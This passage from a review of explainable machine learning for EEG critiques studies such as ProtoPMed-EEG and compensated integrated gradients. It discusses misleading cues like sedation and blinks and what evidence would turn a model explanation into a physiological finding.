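ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUROC was 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, an earlier black-box network, so its design did not visibly reduce accuracy. The evidence that the design raised accuracy is weaker. ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and received 50 seconds of EEG instead of 10, and the extra context may have helped. When Barnett and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test patients, their model had the higher AUROC in 77% of the samples, too few to support their claim of statistical significance. Its AUROC was 0.85 on 1,500 recordings from a second hospital, where the mix of classes and the experts who labelled the recordings also differed.

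Barnett and colleagues say that the explanations have perfect fidelity, but this applies only to steps 2 to 4, because step 1 is still a black box. Two recordings may be close together because both contain a seizure or because both contain the same muscle activity. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians have to infer which qualities made two recordings similar. The prototypes could still make some shortcuts easier to notice, since a neurologist would probably see an obvious artifact if it appeared in every seizure prototype.

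Eight medical staff who weren't EEG experts tested the system. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and each person improved by 11 to 39 points.

The study can't show how much of this improvement came from the explanations, because the screen displayed a prototype alongside a bar chart of the model's predictions. Users could have improved just by choosing the highest bar. One comment was that the probabilities were useful, and another was that the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. Showing some users only the bar chart would have measured what the prototypes added. Recordings that the model gets wrong would be especially informative, since a good explanation should help users overrule the model. Without that comparison, the study supports AI assistance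 in general much better than it supports Hatherley and colleagues' claim about explanations or Rudin's preference for interpretable design.

### Constraining a network to get better attributions

Developers can also restrict a network so that an explanation method works better on it. Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, wanted the speed of integrated gradients without its dependence on an arbitrary baseline. They calculate slower, sampled Shapley values for one example recording x₀, and use the difference to correct the attributions for every other recording x:

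corrected(x) = IG(x) + [Shapley(x₀) − IG(x₀)].

This works exactly if the network processes each electrode separately and adds the results, f(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives electrode i the value hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(0). The Shapley value is hᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of hᵢ over the background recordings. The difference doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the same correction fits every recording.

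If electrodes interact, the correction is not the same for every input. In the toy network x₁ × x₂, with a background of (1, 1) for the Shapley values, the correction for the first input is −1 at the point (2, 3) but 0 at (4, 3). Kawai and colleagues justify their method by saying that the integral of the gradients is the same along any path. This is true only of the total across inputs, because each input's share can depend on the path.

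They compared networks that keep the electrodes separate until the last layer with networks that combine them earlier. One task was detecting seizures, and the other was distinguishing people with alcoholism from healthy controls:

| | Electrodes separate | Electrodes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seizures | 83.4% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy, alcoholism | 69.5% | 77.1% |
| Rank correlation with Shapley values, corrected method | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
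| Rank correlation with Shapley values, ordinary integrated gradients | 0.26 to 0.82 | −0.04 to 0.70 |

The separate networks had more reliable attributions by this measure but were 5.3 and 7.6 points less accurate. The two kinds of network also differed in filter length and number of filters, which may explain some of the accuracy gap. But networks that can't combine electrodes early will miss signs of disease that lie in how brain regions interact.

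Kawai and colleagues conclude that the choice of network should depend on whether reliable explanations or accuracy matters more. But in their tests, Shapley sampling remained consistent on the combined networks, with correlations of at least 0.98, so a developer could keep the more accurate network and use this slower method. They estimate that it takes about 12.2 million network evaluations for 200 recordings, compared with 650,000 for the corrected method. For an audit before release, the extra computing time is probably preferable to losing five points of accuracy.

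Nobody knew what the networks really used, so the Shapley values served as the ground truth in this comparison. But Shapley values also depend on a choice of background.

### Cues that are stable but misleading

A cue can work at every hospital without having anything to do with the disease, and a real sign of disease can be hard to measure consistently:

| | Similar at every hospital | Differs between hospitals |
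|---|---|---|
| Caused by the disease | A slower alpha rhythm in dementia | The size of the alpha rhythm in microvolts, which also depends on the reference |
| Not caused by the disease | The effect of a drug that most patients take | The noise of one clinic's amplifier |

Testing at new hospitals separates the columns of this table, but not the rows.

*Between patterns and predictions* (Krumm, Terziev and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that is easy to interpret and usable in different settings. It places each ten-second stretch of EEG on a map, near reference examples of 11 states, such as wakefulness, deep sleep, seizures and burst suppression (bursts of activity alternating with near silence). A clinician can follow a patient's path across the map. Without retraining the map, the researchers predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest (AUROC 0.83) and bleeding around the brain (0.76),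 and separated normal from abnormal routine EEGs (0.93).

These figures are better evidence about the map than about a finished classifier. For each of the three tasks, the researchers searched more than 10,000 combinations of three features for the one that worked best, which can inflate the result when a group has only 100 patients. The model also uses just four channels, because some of the training recordings had few others. None of the four includes a temporal electrode, so the model could miss activity confined to a temporal lobe. Designing the model to work on many kinds of recording may make it somewhat less accurate.

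The map can mislead even when it is faithful and medically plausible. Burst suppression after cardiac arrest can be a sign of severe brain injury, but deep anaesthesia also causes it. Two patients can therefore lie in the same place on the map when one is badly injured and the other is heavily sedated. The explanations for both patients would be stable from one hospital to the next.

Depression models have a similar problem. In Šarčević and Frid's study, beta activity contributed substantially to the predictions, and slower frontal rhythms received more weight in patients with depression. Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, increase beta activity. Drowsiness weakens alpha and adds slower waves, and the participants were lying down in a quiet, dimly lit room. Without information on the patients' medication or alertness, nobody can tell whether the maps reflect depression, sedatives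 or sleepiness.

### What would make it a physiological finding

An explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis about the brain, but testing that hypothesis takes other evidence. The editorial *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls for checks across patient groups, equipment and data preparation. It also calls for causal methods and interventions to separate features that only correlate with a condition from those that are part of its mechanism.

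Researchers should also state their prediction before they look at new data. A map of five frequency bands at 19 electrodes has 95 cells. If earlier studies of depression had reported differences in 32 of them, five cells picked at random would include at least one of those 32 about 88% of the time. Finding a matching result in the literature afterwards is therefore weak evidence. A useful prediction includes the electrode, frequency band, direction of the difference and the people in whom it should appear.

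The next step is to replicate the finding in new people, preferably by measuring the feature directly. For example, researchers can test whether depression increases frontal beta activity without using a neural network. Replication should also cover different tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a study that found a characteristic link between delta and gamma activity in patients with disorders of consciousness as they listened to sounds, but emphasised that such markers depend on the task.

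Intervention helps to separate explanations that replicate equally well. Removing beta from a recording shows whether the model depends on it. To learn where the beta comes from, researchers have to observe changes in people. The two simplest explanations for extra beta activity make different predictions:

| Comparison | If sedatives cause the extra beta | If depression causes it |
|---|---|---|
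| Patients before their first dose | Same as healthy controls | Higher than in controls |
| People taking the sedative for another reason | Higher than in controls | Same as controls |
| Patients whose dose falls but whose symptoms stay the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| Patients who recover on the same dose | Stays the same | Falls |

The answer could be a mixture. Recovery may also improve sleep, so researchers would have to measure alertness before attributing the last result to mood. A randomised trial would be the strongest test, because random assignment makes people who receive a sedative similar, on average, in other respects to those who don't.

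Barnett and colleagues make a physiological claim that needs this kind of evidence. They take their network's classifications as support for neurologists' proposal that seizures and the periodic or rhythmic patterns around them form a continuum. When they plotted the classifications, the classes formed arms connected by gradual transitions, and the shape recurred when they retrained the network from different random weights.

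But a classifier's scores also fall between classes when it is unsure, and pairs of experts agreed on only 52% of the labels, so the transitions may partly reflect disagreement about the labels. The researchers had also built prototypes between classes into the model. The continuum hypothesis could predict, for example, that a patient's EEG will pass through particular intermediate patterns before a seizure. Researchers could check this in new patients, then test whether antiseizure treatment reverses the sequence.

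### When a non-brain cue is legitimate

Age, sex and blinking can all improve a prediction. Whether to keep them depends on what the model is for:

| Use | Age and sex | Blinks |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Enter them openly, and check errors within each group | Usually remove them, unless they predict the disease wherever the model will be used |
| Prognosis in coma | Enter them openly | Keep them if they add to the bedside examination, and account for sedation |
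| Biomarker research | Match the groups or compare people of the same age and sex | Remove them, unless eye movement is the subject |

In screening, age is often a legitimate risk factor, but it is counted twice if a model infers it from the EEG and the doctor then adjusts for it again. Suppose a disease affects 10% of everyone tested but 30% of 80-year-olds, and an 80-year-old's EEG contains a sign that doubles the odds. The correct odds are 3/7 × 2 = 6/7, a probability of 46%. A model that has also inferred the patient's age reaches the same 46% by multiplying the overall odds of 1/9 by 7.7. If the doctor treats that factor of 7.7 as evidence independent of age and applies it to the 30% risk for 80-year-olds, the result is 77%.

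Rudin raises a similar objection to black boxes, that people can't combine a score with other information unless they know what the score already includes. Even a model that takes age as a separate input, as SCORE-AI does, may also infer age from the EEG, so the developer still has to check how well the model separates patients from controls of the same age.

Sex can be a useful risk factor too, though a higher overall score may not justify more missed cases in men. Removing all information about sex from the EEG could also remove real signs of disease that differ between men and women, so checking the error rates for each sex is a better first step.

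For the family of a patient in a coma, it matters little whether a correct prognosis was based on brain activity or blinking. Blinks, which counted towards a good outcome in Jonas and colleagues' network, can therefore be a reasonable cue. But a doctor at the bedside can already see the patient blink, so the developer should test whether the model improves on the clinical examination, and whether it still does so among patients with similar sedation.

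A prognosis also depends on the care that patients received. A well-known neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care. Asthma helped the network predict deaths accurately under that policy, but it would have been dangerous to use those predictions to decide who needed intensive care. After cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes withdraw life support partly because the EEG suggests a poor outcome. A model trained on those deaths may learn which EEGs led doctors to stop treatment, and using it to decide when to withdraw life support could make its predictions come true.

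Biomarker research has the strictest requirements, because the aim is to learn about the disease. Someone studying differences between male and female brains could accept the fall from 78% to 74% after Jochmann and colleagues removed heart and eye components, though it would be a loss to someone who only wanted to identify a patient's sex. Age needs more care than an eye artifact because ageing and dementia can both slow the EEG, so removing everything that correlates with age may also remove signs of the disease. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age keeps the slowing in the data and shows how much of it age alone doesn't explain.
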